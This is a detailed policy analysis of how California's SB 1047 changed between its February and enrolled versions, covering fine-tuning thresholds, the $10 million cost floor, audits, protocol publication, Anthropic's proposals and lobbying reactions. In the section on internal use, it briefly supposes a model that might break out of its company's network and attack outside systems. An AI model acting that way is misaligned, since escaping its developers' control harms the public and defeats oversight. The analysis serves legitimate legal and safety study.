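In *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explained that people who built on an existing model did not need to do anything, because all the requirements fell on the original developer. In Asterisk's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, he gave the example of Meta's planned Llama-3 400B. If it turned out to be a covered model, Meta would have to meet the requirements, but developers who modified it would not.

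The February text worried companies that publish open models, since they can't control what others do with copies. It set no limit on how much training others could add. If Meta had trained a model with 10^26 operations and another company had then added 10^27, the second company would have done about 91 percent of the training, but the result would arguably still have been a derivative of Meta's model.

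The same definition could have let companies avoid the bill. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raised the possibility that a company could take an existing model, train it for ten times as long and call it a derivative. According to the essay, courts would probably handle such cases sensibly, but the text should still be fixed so that a model stopped being a derivative once someone had added more than 25 percent to its training computation or its cost.

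The exception for models trained "entirely independently" was unclear. Hyperdimensional's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* argued that the exception might cover a fine-tuned version of Llama. On that reading, the fine-tuned model would not have counted as a derivative, and whoever fine-tuned it could have owed the full duties.

### A quarter of the original training

The 16 May version of the bill still had only the exception for independent training. The 5 June version added a second, for models fine-tuned with more than 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, the threshold would have been 5 × 10^25.

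In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz called this "The Big Fix" and wrote that it was essentially what he had suggested. He reasoned that a company using less than a quarter of the original computing power relies mostly on the original developer's work, so the original developer should still bear the consequences. He thought the exact percentage was negotiable.

The rule only worked if the fine-tuner knew how much computing power the original developer had used. The June version of the bill therefore required developers who let others fine-tune their models to give those fine-tuners enough information to work out whether they had passed the limit. A developer would probably have had to disclose the size of its training run.

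The 5 June print was also unclear about models fine-tuned above the limit. Such a model was no longer a derivative, but it was a covered model only if it met the ordinary tests of 10^26 operations and $100 million, and the text did not specify whether the original training counted toward them. Suppose a company added 3 × 10^25 operations to a model that had used 10^26. If the original training counted, the company would have been the developer of a new covered model. If it did not, the new model would have been neither covered nor a derivative. Counting the original training makes more sense.

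### A fixed number of operations

The Assembly privacy committee replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, which first appeared in the 20 June version of the bill. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least that much computing power created a new covered model, while fine-tuning it with less produced a derivative.

Replacing the percentage with a fixed threshold made little difference for the smallest covered models, since 25 percent of 10^26 operations is 2.5 × 10^25, close to the new limit of 3 × 10^25. The two rules gave the same limit for an original model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Above that size, the fixed threshold relieved the original developer of responsibility after less fine-tuning. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the percentage rule would have left the original developer responsible until someone added 2.5 × 10^26, whereas the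 fixed threshold was only 3 percent of the original training compute. Fine-tuners also no longer needed to know the exact size of the original training run, though they still had to know whether the original was a covered model.

The committee rewrote the definition of a developer at the same time. In the California Legislature's June analysis, its staff worried that the old list of exclusions created loopholes. For example, if OpenAI bought a computing cluster and used it only to train its next model, it might have claimed the exclusion for computing clusters. The new definition said a developer was a person that performed the "initial training" of a covered model, either from scratch or by enough fine-tuning. It no longer mentioned owners, so a company that bought a finished model and never trained it would apparently not have been a developer.

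The staff doubted that the new threshold was low enough. It left the original developer responsible for modifications that used up to nearly a third as much computing power as the original training, and the staff wrote that it was "not clear" whether anyone could guarantee a model's safety over that range. OpenAI told its customers that a model's behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the staff put at roughly 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). That is about one 65-millionth of GPT-4's training data, which contained 13 trillion tokens according to leaked and possibly unreliable figures.

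A lower threshold would have helped the original developers but turned more fine-tuners into developers. The committee did not choose a lower one itself, but it let the Frontier Model Division change the threshold starting in 2027, provided that the new figure reflected technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and that the definition applied to the models posing the greatest risk.

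This gave people who fine-tune open models a new worry. Because the 3 July print set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, a run that created no duties in 2026 might create them a year later. The staff's evidence that a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behavior would have given the Division a reason to lower the threshold.

### What the $10 million floor added

The August amendments kept the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and added a cost threshold. The computing power had to cost more than $10 million at average cloud prices when the fine-tuning started, a figure that would have risen with inflation from 2026. Calvin described the cost threshold as a permanent protection for open models, because no agency could change it.

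In 2024, the floor probably made no difference to who was a developer. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly 40 percent of the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, and rents for $2.50 an hour. Then 3 × 10^25 operations take

(3 × 10^25) / (4 × 10^14) = 7.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds,

or about 20.8 million chip-hours, which cost about $52 million. The answer depends on the price and on how efficiently the chips run. Mowshowitz cites a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, or $110 million on older A100 chips. The cost of fine-tuning at the threshold would be 30 percent of those figures.

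| Price assumption | Cost of 3 × 10^25 operations | Operations that $10 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| $2.50 per chip-hour, as above | $52 million | 5.8 × 10^24 |
| Clark's estimate for A100 chips | $33 million | 9.1 × 10^24 |
| Clark's lower estimate | $21 million | 1.4 × 10^25 |

Under any of these assumptions, a company that reached the compute threshold had already spent far more than $10 million, so the cost test excluded no one.

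The floor mattered because the Government Operations Agency could still have changed the compute threshold later, with the approval of the Board of Frontier Models. If it had lowered the threshold to 10^24 operations, reaching it by fine-tuning would have cost about $1.7 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. A startup that spent $2 million on fine-tuning would then have become a developer under the July text but not under the enrolled text. Under the enrolled text, lowering the threshold below about 6 × 10^24 operations would have brought in no new developers at the same chip-hour price.

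Once computing prices fell enough for 3 × 10^25 operations to cost less than $10 million, a company could have passed the compute threshold without becoming a developer. Prices would have had to fall by about half from Clark's lower estimate, or by about four-fifths from the $52 million figure. As with the $100 million test, only the Legislature could have lowered the $10 million floor.

### Fine-tunes that fit neither definition

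The August amendments added the same wording about cost to two definitions. In the definition of a covered model, it meant, as Calvin described, that a fine-tuner had to pass both the compute and cost limits to become a developer. But under the California Legislature's enrolled text, a fine-tuned copy also had to cost more than $10 million to fine-tune before it counted as a derivative.

| Computing power used for fine-tuning | Cost of $10 million or less | Cost above $10 million |
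|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 × 10^25 operations | Neither | Covered model derivative |
| More than 3 × 10^25 operations | Neither | New covered model |

Under the amended bill, fine-tuning a covered model could create a new covered model or a derivative only if it cost more than $10 million. Nearly all ordinary fine-tuning in 2024 cost less than that, and nobody could have bought the 3 × 10^25 operations needed to create a new covered model for so little. Read literally, the bill would have treated a company that spent $5 million fine-tuning a covered model as having created neither a new covered model nor a derivative.

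No commentator seems to have raised this point at the time, and the literal reading rests on the wording alone. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* says the opposite, that the original developer was still responsible for a fine-tune that cost less than $10 million. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend called the definition of a developer "rather straightforward", which is fair because the problem is in the definition of a derivative.

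The gap would have mattered most for a company's own products. Companies usually train a base model and then fine-tune it to answer questions and refuse dangerous requests. If the base model cost $200 million and the fine-tuning cost $5 million, the company could have argued from the bill's literal wording that the ban on unreasonably risky releases did not apply to its chatbot, even if the chatbot was the only version it sold. This would have brought back something like the loophole for copied models that the Assembly committee closed in June.

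The state could have pointed out that the enrolled text also counted a copy "combined with other software" as a derivative, and that a chatbot normally runs with an interface, filters and other programs. A copy also counted if someone had modified it in ways unrelated to fine-tuning, such as giving it access to new tools. Most fine-tuned models in practical use would have met one of these conditions. The company could have replied that the bill had a specific rule for fine-tuning, and that courts usually prefer a specific rule to a general one.

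The state could also have argued, though not convincingly, that the chatbot was itself a covered model because its full training had used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. By that reasoning, every fine-tuned version of a covered model would also be a covered model, and the separate fine-tuning threshold would serve no purpose.

The state's best argument would probably have been that the drafters made a mistake. California courts sometimes correct such mistakes when the literal words would defeat a law's purpose. In *People v. Skinner* (1985), the California Supreme Court read "and" as "or" in a test for legal insanity, because it did not believe that voters had meant to narrow the defence so drastically when they approved the test. A court could have treated the $10 million condition similarly, since Calvin presented it as protection for people who fine-tune models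 and gave no sign that it should also free the original developer. A cheap fine-tune would then have been a derivative, as Mowshowitz assumed.

Even on the literal reading, the original developer would have had to consider cheap fine-tuning in its tests. Its protocol had to explain how the tests dealt with later modifications, and the definition of a modification set no minimum cost. If $50,000 of fine-tuning could remove a model's refusals and make it help with biological weapons, the developer could not have ignored this just because the modified copy was not a derivative. If someone then used the copy in an attack, the state could still have argued that the original model had materially enabled the harm.

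*Thoughts on SB 1047* had proposed that developers should consider only modifications that added less than 25 percent to the original computation or cost and used methods that researchers would invent within about two years. The definition in the enrolled text included neither limit, but the reasonable care standard would probably have had a similar effect, since it did not require developers to anticipate unknown methods.

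### Several people working on one model

One group may fine-tune an open model and publish the result, and others may then fine-tune that version, perhaps without knowing how much the first group spent. According to Calvin, the August amendments made clear that people became developers only by spending the entire threshold amount themselves. Under the enrolled definition, that spending could go toward fine-tuning a derivative rather than the original model.

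Suppose one company had spent $40 million fine-tuning an open model and published it, and a university had then spent $1 million improving it. The university would have had no developer's duties, even though the finished model had received $41 million of fine-tuning. If the bill had combined different groups' spending, small groups might have avoided popular open models for fear that their contribution would push the total over the limit.

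The rule could also have encouraged companies to split a large project. Two companies could each have spent $8 million on the same model, one after the other, and both stayed under the floor. Calvin argued that common law standards would prevent people from coordinating their runs to evade the rule. The bill addressed the problem more directly, because its definition of a "person" had included a "group of persons acting in concert" since February. The state could therefore have treated the two companies as one developer, but it would have had to prove that they were working together, perhaps from contracts or messages. If the second company had found the first one's model online and decided to improve it, the state could not have treated them as one developer.

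Larger independent projects could have produced a model with no responsible developer. Suppose two unconnected companies each added 2 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning to the same model, at a cost of about $35 million each. The combined 4 × 10^25 operations would have been too many for the result to count as a derivative of the original model. If the covered model test counted the total, the result would have been a new covered model, but neither company would have done enough of the fine-tuning to be its developer. The original developer could then have argued that it was no longer responsible for the model. Few groups could have afforded this in 2024, so the problem would have arisen in practice only as prices fell.

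### How far this answered the open-model objection

The June amendments helped companies that publish open models by limiting, for the first time, their responsibility for expensive modifications. The August amendments helped people who fine-tune those models, but the spending floor mainly protected them from a risk that the June amendments had created. Under the February version, as Mowshowitz read it, fine-tuners had no duties however much they spent.

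The June limits did not satisfy the main opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that under the 5 June version, developers might still have to pay for "downstream uses over which they have no control", and that this would discourage them from publishing their models. It wanted the user who intended the harm to be liable. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported, when the July version was current, that Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, had told lawmakers the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses".

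Some critics rejected any threshold. In a16z's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha*, Midha, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, said the $100 million test had the same basic flaw as the compute test, because both regulated models when the law should focus on malicious uses. The same argument applies to the $10 million floor. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), an essay published by the research lab Answer.AI, stresses a related distinction between a model, such as GPT-4o, and an application built on it, such as ChatGPT. For people who think responsibility should begin with the application or its user, a higher fine-tuning threshold reduced the problem but did not remove it.

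Mowshowitz replied that a publisher can easily add safeguards that strangers can remove at little cost. He argued that if any modification ended the publisher's responsibility, there would be almost no rules for open models. *Thoughts on SB 1047* accepted that the spring version would in practice have prevented companies from publishing models with hazardous capabilities, and described this as a reasonable trade-off because nobody can reverse the publication of weights. But the essay did not present the case as clear-cut, and said such a ban would probably be a mistake if open models did not pose a substantial risk.

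The reply is convincing for cheap modifications. A company cannot control what strangers do with its model, but it can decide whether to publish the weights and can test beforehand how easily someone could remove the safeguards. The reply is less convincing when a stranger spends $30 million, because the original company could hardly run every experiment that budget allows. At $2.50 per chip-hour, $30 million buys about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, so the original company would still have been responsible under the enrolled text.

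By lowering the compute threshold, the agency could have shifted responsibility for some fine-tuned models from the company that published the original to whoever fine-tuned it, but it could not have done so for fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million. The staff's figures suggest that this cheaper fine-tuning was the greater concern, since a few hundred thousand tokens can already change how a model behaves. Nobody who fine-tuned a model that cheaply would have become a developer, whatever the compute threshold, so the company that published the original would still have had to plan for such changes.

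## Duties that the August text kept or tightened

The August amendments kept the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and extended it to more uses inside the company. Developers would also have had to publish documents that would have gone only to a state office under the July version, and to hire outside auditors two years sooner. Most accounts of the amendments describe their concessions to industry, which included the changes to sworn certifications and early penalties.

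### The ban on release

Both versions prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of a critical harm. The 3 July print covered the risk that the model or a derivative "can cause or enable" such a harm, while the enrolled text covered the risk that the model "will cause or materially enable" one.

The change from "can" to "will" shifted the focus from what a model is able to do to what is likely to happen. Suppose a company has a model that can design a dangerous pathogen, but offers it only to 20 vaccine laboratories, checks every user's identity and logs every question. Because the model *can* enable a catastrophe, the state could have argued that the July text barred even this limited release. Under the enrolled text, the state would have had to show that the remaining chance of misuse was unreasonable.

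The July version also required reasonable safeguards before release, so a developer could already have argued that safeguards could make a dangerous model acceptable. The requirement would have made little sense otherwise. The August wording settled the question in the developer's favour.

The word "materially", which the bill did not define, excluded trivial help. If terrorists who already know how to make a nerve agent use a model to translate a supplier's invoice, the model has arguably enabled the attack, but only trivially. Calvin explained that if a criminal modifies a safe model to make it dangerous, but could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the original developer has not materially enabled the harm. A new exclusion likewise left out harms that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of a model did not cause or materially enable.

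In June, the Assembly committee removed a condition under which a harm counted only if it would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. The August text brought back part of this condition, applying a similar test only when a model *enabled* a harm. If a model caused mass casualties by its own actions, the harm would have counted even if the developer showed that a person could have done the same thing.

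The drafters did not add "materially" to every clause. The testing clause, for example, still required developers to evaluate the risk of "causing or enabling" a critical harm. The omission probably made no difference, because the definition of critical harm now covered only harms that a model caused or materially enabled.

Two other changes to that definition made it wider:

- The July print excluded harms from information that was accessible from sources other than a covered model. The enrolled text excluded them only if an ordinary person could reasonably get the information elsewhere. Calvin's example is a model that combines obscure virology papers into a plan for a biological weapon. Every paper might be public, but only an expert could have put them together.
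- The July clause on cyberattacks covered a model that gave precise instructions for an attack. The enrolled text added a model that carries out the attack itself. A separate clause already covered models acting with limited human oversight, but a criminal who closely supervised a model as it attacked a power grid might have fallen between the two.

### Use inside the company

In the July text, the ban applied when a developer used a covered model "commercially or publicly" or made it available for such use. The enrolled text covered any use by the developer except use exclusively for training the model, reasonably evaluating it or complying with the law.

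Suppose a company trains a model and, instead of selling it, uses it to write code, run experiments and manage the company's computers. The company's own tests suggest a serious risk that the model will break out of the network and attack outside systems. Under the July text, the company could have argued that internal research was neither commercial nor public. The state might have replied that a company's research serves its business, but it could have lost that argument. Under the enrolled text, the company would have had to stop using the model this way if the risk of a critical harm was unreasonable.

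The exceptions were fairly narrow. They covered training and evaluation of *the covered model*, so using one model to help build its successor would probably not have qualified. The use also had to relate "exclusively" to those purposes, so a company could not have given a risky model to all its engineers for their daily work and counted that as evaluation.

The July text required a developer to assess a model's dangers before "using" it, with no exception for tests. Read literally, this meant the developer had to finish the assessment before running the model to find out what it could do. The August amendments gave the assessment rule and the ban the same exceptions. This let developers test a model before finishing the assessment and made clear that they had to assess it before ordinary internal use.

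The August amendments also extended the ban to "foreseeably public" use. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. A company that shared a covered model that loosely could hardly have defended itself by saying it never meant to make the model public.

However, under a new exception, the developer's duties, including the ban, would not have applied to a product to the extent that they strictly conflicted with a federal government contract. The bill would still have covered the same model when the developer sold it to anyone else.

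### Publishing the protocol

Under the July text, a developer had to give the Frontier Model Division a copy of its safety and security protocol and send any changes within 10 business days. The enrolled text required the developer to "conspicuously publish" a redacted copy, send the same copy to the Attorney General, and provide the full version on request. The developer had to publish an updated copy within 30 days, but only for material changes.

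Under the August text, the public would have gained access to documents that the July text had not required anyone to publish, but the state would no longer have received every full protocol automatically. An official who saw only the redacted copy would have had to suspect a problem before asking for the full version.

A developer could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or information that state or federal law made confidential. A developer could easily have justified removing a list of questions that produce instructions for a weapon, but trade secrets were more likely to cause disputes. California law treats information as a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company could have claimed that many of its testing methods met this definition.

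Calvin expected audits to keep developers from misusing redactions. The enrolled text supports him. It required auditors to check compliance with all the developer's main duties, including the limits on redaction, and required the developer to show them unredacted material where they needed it.

The publication rule also appears in the list of things a developer had to do before starting to train a covered model. Under a literal reading, a company would have had to publish its protocol before training began, and competitors would have learned that a very large model was coming. A court might not have applied the timing strictly to every item, because the list also includes an annual review, which nobody can complete in advance. But a developer could publish a protocol before training just as easily as it could send a copy to the Division, a duty that the July text put in the same list.

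### Records of changes and tests

The July print set no period for keeping protocols. The enrolled text would have required a developer to keep the full protocol, with records and dates of every revision, while the model was available and for five years afterwards. The same period would have applied to audit reports and test records.

For an open model, the period might never have ended. The text referred to the time during which the model "is made available" without specifying by whom, and others can keep offering copies long after the developer stops. For a model that a company used only internally, the period had no obvious starting point, because the model was never available to the public.

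The dates could have mattered in court, because a company that weakened its protocol two days before a release would have had trouble explaining the change as a routine improvement. The record of dates partly made up for the loss of the pass mark that the July text had required before training, since a developer could still have changed its standards but would have had to keep evidence of when.

The duty to record specific tests and their results before release served a similar purpose, but developers had to make the records only "as and when reasonably possible". The enrolled text expressly entitled the Attorney General to see protocols and audit reports on request, but not these records. The state could still have subpoenaed them, and an auditor could have asked for them directly.

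### Earlier audits

The June version, as shown by passages deleted in the July print, would have required developers from 2028 to get a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The July version replaced this with a yearly outside audit, also from 2028, and dropped the accreditation scheme. The auditor would have written a report listing any violations and recommending improvements, but a bad report would not by itself have blocked a release.

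The enrolled text kept the yearly report and moved its start to 1 January 2026. Calvin's summary does not mention the new date, but LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) places it in the 22 August print, so the Assembly made the change in one of August's two rounds of amendments.

This would have meant two more years of audits for a developer. The July text included the latest audit report in the annual certification to the Division, while the enrolled text also required the developer to publish a redacted copy, so customers, journalists and injured people could have read about any violations the auditor found. An embarrassing report might have put pressure on a company even when the state could not yet seek the main civil penalty.

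The audit requirement would have begun on 1 January 2026, a year before the binding rules for auditors were due. The board that had to approve those rules would not have had its full membership until the day the requirement began. The first auditors would therefore probably have had only "best practices for auditors" to follow, at a time when hardly anyone had audited a company's precautions against catastrophic AI risk. Starting audits in 2028 would have left a year to learn from the rules, but the bill would then have required no outside check on the first covered models.

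### The mistake in the auditor penalty

The penalty clause for auditors refers to paragraph (6) of section 22603(e), which covers publishing reports, instead of paragraph (7), which bans misrepresentation. An auditor who lied would still have been liable under the clause's general wording on intentional violations.

Section 22603(e) contains another wrong reference. It required auditors to follow regulations issued under subdivision (d) of section 11547.6 of the Government Code, but subdivision (d) covers the compute thresholds, and the audit rules are in subdivision (e). Both references are one place too early, most likely because a drafter added an item to each list and forgot to update the references to the later items.

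The penalty amounts were also unclear. The wording of the $50,000 limit for a first violation covered only the section on computing clusters, while the $100,000 limit for later violations and the $10 million limit for related ones were worded more generally. An auditor might have argued that the clause set no penalty for a first offence, while the state might have argued that only the $10 million limit applied. A court would probably have looked for a more sensible reading, such as applying the $50,000 limit to auditors too.

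The mistake about paragraph (6) cannot come from the July print, which contained neither the ban on misrepresentation nor a penalty for auditors. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists only two prints between July and the enrolled version, dated 19 and 22 August. Calvin's summary of the mid-August package already mentions penalties for auditors who lie, which makes 19 August the likelier origin. But the 22 August amendments could have made a correct reference wrong by inserting an earlier paragraph, so either print remains possible. Enrolment is a less likely cause. LegiPlex's comparison of the last two versions shows small corrections, such as "operable" to "operative", which suggests that someone was still fixing errors and missed this one.

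### After the Frontier Model Division

Calvin said the amendments removed the Division because of worries about "excessive institutional overhead". Its work did not all go to one place:

| Task | 3 July | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving protocols | Division, in full | Attorney General, redacted, with the full copy on request |
| Receiving compliance and incident reports | Division | Attorney General |
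| Setting rules for audits | Division, through guidance | Government Operations Agency, through binding regulations |
| Updating the compute thresholds | Division | Government Operations Agency |
| Issuing safety guidance | Division | Government Operations Agency |
| Publishing summaries of compliance reports and anonymised incident reports | Division | No one required to do so |

Developers would no longer have had to pay the Division's fees, but their reports would have gone directly to the Attorney General, who could have sued them. Under the July text, specialists would have read the reports first and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. The Attorney General's lawyers could have hired experts, but the enrolled text did not require the lawyers to review the reports. Developers would still have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the August text widened the definition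 of an incident to expressly include the theft of a derivative model's weights, such as those of a fine-tuned chatbot.

The Government Operations Agency would have needed approval for its regulations and guidance from the Board of Frontier Models, which would have supervised the Division under the July version. The August text expanded the board from five members to nine, adding seats for experts in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Members could not have had a financial interest in a company the board regulated, so the AI industry seat could not have gone to someone with shares in a major developer.

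The agency had to update the compute thresholds by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but it could not change the $100 million threshold, as the legal blog Inside Global Tech notes. The amendments also loosened the standard for setting the compute thresholds. In July, the definition was supposed to cover the models posing "the greatest risk", which the enrolled text changed to "significant risk". Under the new wording, the agency could more easily have justified including a second tier of models, as long as they cost enough to train.

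The July text also required developers to consider guidance from the Division, NIST and other reputable standard-setting organisations. The enrolled text replaced the Division with the agency and added the federal AI Safety Institute and "industry best practices". Developers still only had to consider these sources, so the change did not revive the old duty to implement whatever a competitor did.

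### Prices and contractors

The August amendments dropped the July version's requirement that developers selling access to covered models, and operators of computing clusters, publish uniform prices for a given quality and quantity. The July text would have let cluster operators offer discounts to public bodies, universities and noncommercial researchers, but it had no similar exception for startups, so a cloud company that gave a startup free computing time might have broken the rule. Calvin said startups and larger companies had both warned of unintended consequences.

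The whistleblower changes were smaller. The July text would have required contractors and subcontractors to run their own anonymous reporting systems and notify their staff of their rights. The enrolled text placed these duties on the developer alone. The developer would have had to open its own system to contractors' employees and give them the same anonymity and protection against retaliation. Contractors and subcontractors still could not have stopped their employees from taking concerns to the Attorney General, or punished them for doing so.

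## Who asked for the August changes and what later laws kept

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, had requested many of the August amendments three weeks before the Assembly Appropriations Committee adopted them. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks, that it did not support the bill but would if the Legislature made all the changes listed in the letter. It said it might or might not support a bill with only some of them.

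### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic agreed that the largest developers should have a safety plan, be honest about it and have an incentive to make it work, but it objected to the state judging in advance whether the plan was good enough. Anthropic's own plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was less than a year old. The company's leaders had spent months drafting it and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic therefore thought the state could easily choose the wrong rules and lock the industry into them.

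Under its alternative, developers would publish a plan but decide its contents themselves. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a developer had no plan, didn't follow its plan, lied about it or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a developer would share liability if its plan fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to the catastrophe, even if a criminal had misused the model.

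Anthropic defended this last rule by contrasting AI developers with laptop manufacturers. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts do not blame the manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent it. But a developer can train an AI model to refuse, so Anthropic thought developers should have a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them.

The proposal relied heavily on companies' fear of liability after a disaster. That is a weakness in any such rule, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Anthropic did not address this in the letter.

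### What the Legislature accepted

| Anthropic's request | August result |
|---|---|
| Before harm, enforce only against a missing or ignored plan, false statements about it, or imminent catastrophic risk | Halfway: penalties need harm or imminent risk, but injunctions are available for any violation |
| Make the plan's quality a factor in judging reasonable care after a catastrophe | Granted, and extended to cases without a catastrophe |
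| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and let the Government Operations Agency raise the thresholds | Halfway: no Division, but the agency can also lower the compute thresholds, issue guidance and make rules for auditors |
| Publish a redacted plan and keep a copy for five years, with no state filing | Mostly granted, but the Attorney General also gets a copy |
| Remove perjury | Granted |
| Stop requiring exact, repeatable test plans before training | Mostly granted: developers record their tests before release |
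| Allow outside testing before the risk assessment is finished | Granted |
| Remove uniform pricing | Granted |
| Set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Halfway: a $10 million floor, no percentage, and the compute threshold stays |
| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage of a few copies | Halfway: the text no longer names deletion, but does not add secure storage |
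| Drop the catch-all class of critical harms and exclude US military and intelligence operations | Catch-all kept; an exception covers conflicts with federal contracts |
| Limit whistleblower rules to direct employees and to problems with the plan | Mostly refused, though contractors no longer need their own reporting systems |
| Remove customer checks by cloud companies | Refused |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident | Refused |

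The compromise on enforcement before harm was stricter than Anthropic's proposal in one way and probably more lenient in another. If a company followed its plan but the Attorney General considered the plan inadequate, the state could still have sought an injunction before anyone was hurt. Anthropic had wanted to prevent this. But if a company ignored its own plan and nobody was hurt or in imminent danger, it would not have owed the main penalty, even though Anthropic had accepted early enforcement for that violation. (The letter did not specify whether such enforcement should include penalties.)

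Anthropic's fine-tuning request differed from the August text more than it appears to. Anthropic's threshold was 10 percent of the original model's cost, which would always have been more than $10 million because a covered model had to cost more than $100 million. The August text kept the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, which cost about $52 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. Someone fine-tuning a $200 million model would therefore have become a developer after spending $20 million under Anthropic's proposal, compared with about $52 million under the August text. For a $1 billion model, Anthropic's threshold would have been $100 million, so the August text would have been stricter.

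Some changes went against the spirit of Anthropic's letter. Anthropic had not asked for the wider ban on risky use inside the developer's own company, or for injunctions when no harm had occurred. It had objected to the "reasonable assurance" standard, but it proposed that the state stop regulating what a safety plan contains. The Legislature instead set a different standard for the plan's contents.

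### How Wiener and Anthropic described the result

Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times. Calvin credited conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers, without naming Anthropic. Both accounts are plausible. Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had also attacked the perjury clause, for example, so Anthropic may not have been the only cause of the changes it requested in its letter.

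On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between Anthropic's own proposal and the original bill. It thought the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs but was not certain, and it did not directly ask him to sign. It considered compliance feasible, expected that serious misuse of AI might be possible within one to three years, and doubted that Congress would act in time.

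Anthropic still called injunctions before any harm had occurred "a vector for overreach". It also worried about audits, because the Government Operations Agency would issue both the non-binding safety guidance and the binding rules for auditors. Developers might have felt obliged to follow the guidance to get a good audit report. Anthropic thought the arrangement would probably not work this way, but found the text ambiguous.

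The company partly blamed the bill's supporters for the opposition, because they had underrated the harm that unnecessary rules could do until very late.

### Supporters who wanted a stronger bill

Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* described the amended bill as having "a little less teeth", but the advocacy group still defended it and thought its basic framework was intact. The group wrongly wrote that the Attorney General could now seek an injunction only after a catastrophe, when the amendments had removed the harm condition from injunctions.

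A week before the amendments, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". That was the July text, which still had early penalties and sworn certifications. By that standard, the August text arguably fell below the minimum on both points. But the Los Angeles Times still listed Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, among the bill's supporters on 16 August.

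The sponsors also accepted the compromise. When the Assembly passed the bill, Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, one of the sponsors, called the vote "a watershed moment" in the group's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024).

### Opponents after the amendments

OpenAI (2024) announced its opposition to the bill on 21 August, the same day as Anthropic's more favourable letter. OpenAI argued that biological, chemical and nuclear risks were national security matters, and that federal agencies had the necessary expertise. It said state agencies would compete with federal ones for the few qualified people. It also argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that engineers and companies might leave California. OpenAI thought states should instead deal with issues such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

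Wiener replied that OpenAI did not criticise "a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because OpenAI mentioned the safety protocols and the Board of Frontier Models but objected only to California being in charge of them. That objection would have applied equally to the February text, and no change to the developer's duties could have answered it.

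Meta declined to discuss the amendments with the Los Angeles Times. A week before the amendments, its state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, had called SB 1047 "a really hard bill to red line and fix" and said the company's main concern was innovation, especially in open models. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta both sent Wiener letters of concern. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had set out its objections on 2 August, before the amendments. The amendments removed the perjury clause it had criticised but did not address its broader claim that the bill would hinder investment and weaken the United States' lead in AI.

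The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) acknowledged that the amendments had dealt with perjury and the timing of training, but insisted that no amount of clarification could fix the bill. The Chamber compared a model to an engine. It argued that the bill would require the engine's designer to guarantee that nobody could ever use it in an unreasonably dangerous car, and would make the designer automatically liable if someone did.

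This was a poor description of the amended text, which required reasonable care and did not make developers automatically liable. Anthropic's laptop comparison also shows a relevant difference, since an engine cannot recognise what its user is trying to do. But that difference matters less for open models, because strangers can retrain them not to refuse. The Chamber gave the example of someone who fine-tunes a model on weapons data that the original developer never used. The developer would still have had to consider that possibility in its tests.

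The Chamber also asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if any possibility of a critical harm remained. Under ordinary negligence law it could, because reasonable care does not require removing every risk. The Chamber also complained that critical harms included automated phishing campaigns, which was true only of campaigns that did catastrophic damage.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), dated 22 August, asked for a veto, arguing that the bill was premature and duplicated federal work.

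### Members of Congress and academics

On 15 August, the day the committee approved the amendments, eight Democratic House members from California asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. GovTech's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill* quotes them as saying the bill created economic risks "with very little public safety benefit".

Two of the eight responded to the amendments four days later. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the Assembly speaker that Wiener had made "great improvements", and they singled out the new public reporting rules. They also supported the whistleblower protections and the research purpose of CalCompute. They still opposed the bill "even as amended", for several reasons:

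- The standards, benchmarks and tests that developers would need to comply were badly underdeveloped.
- Federal controls on the physical tools for making weapons would do more good than rules on models.
- If California restricted open models, developers elsewhere could still publish them on the internet.
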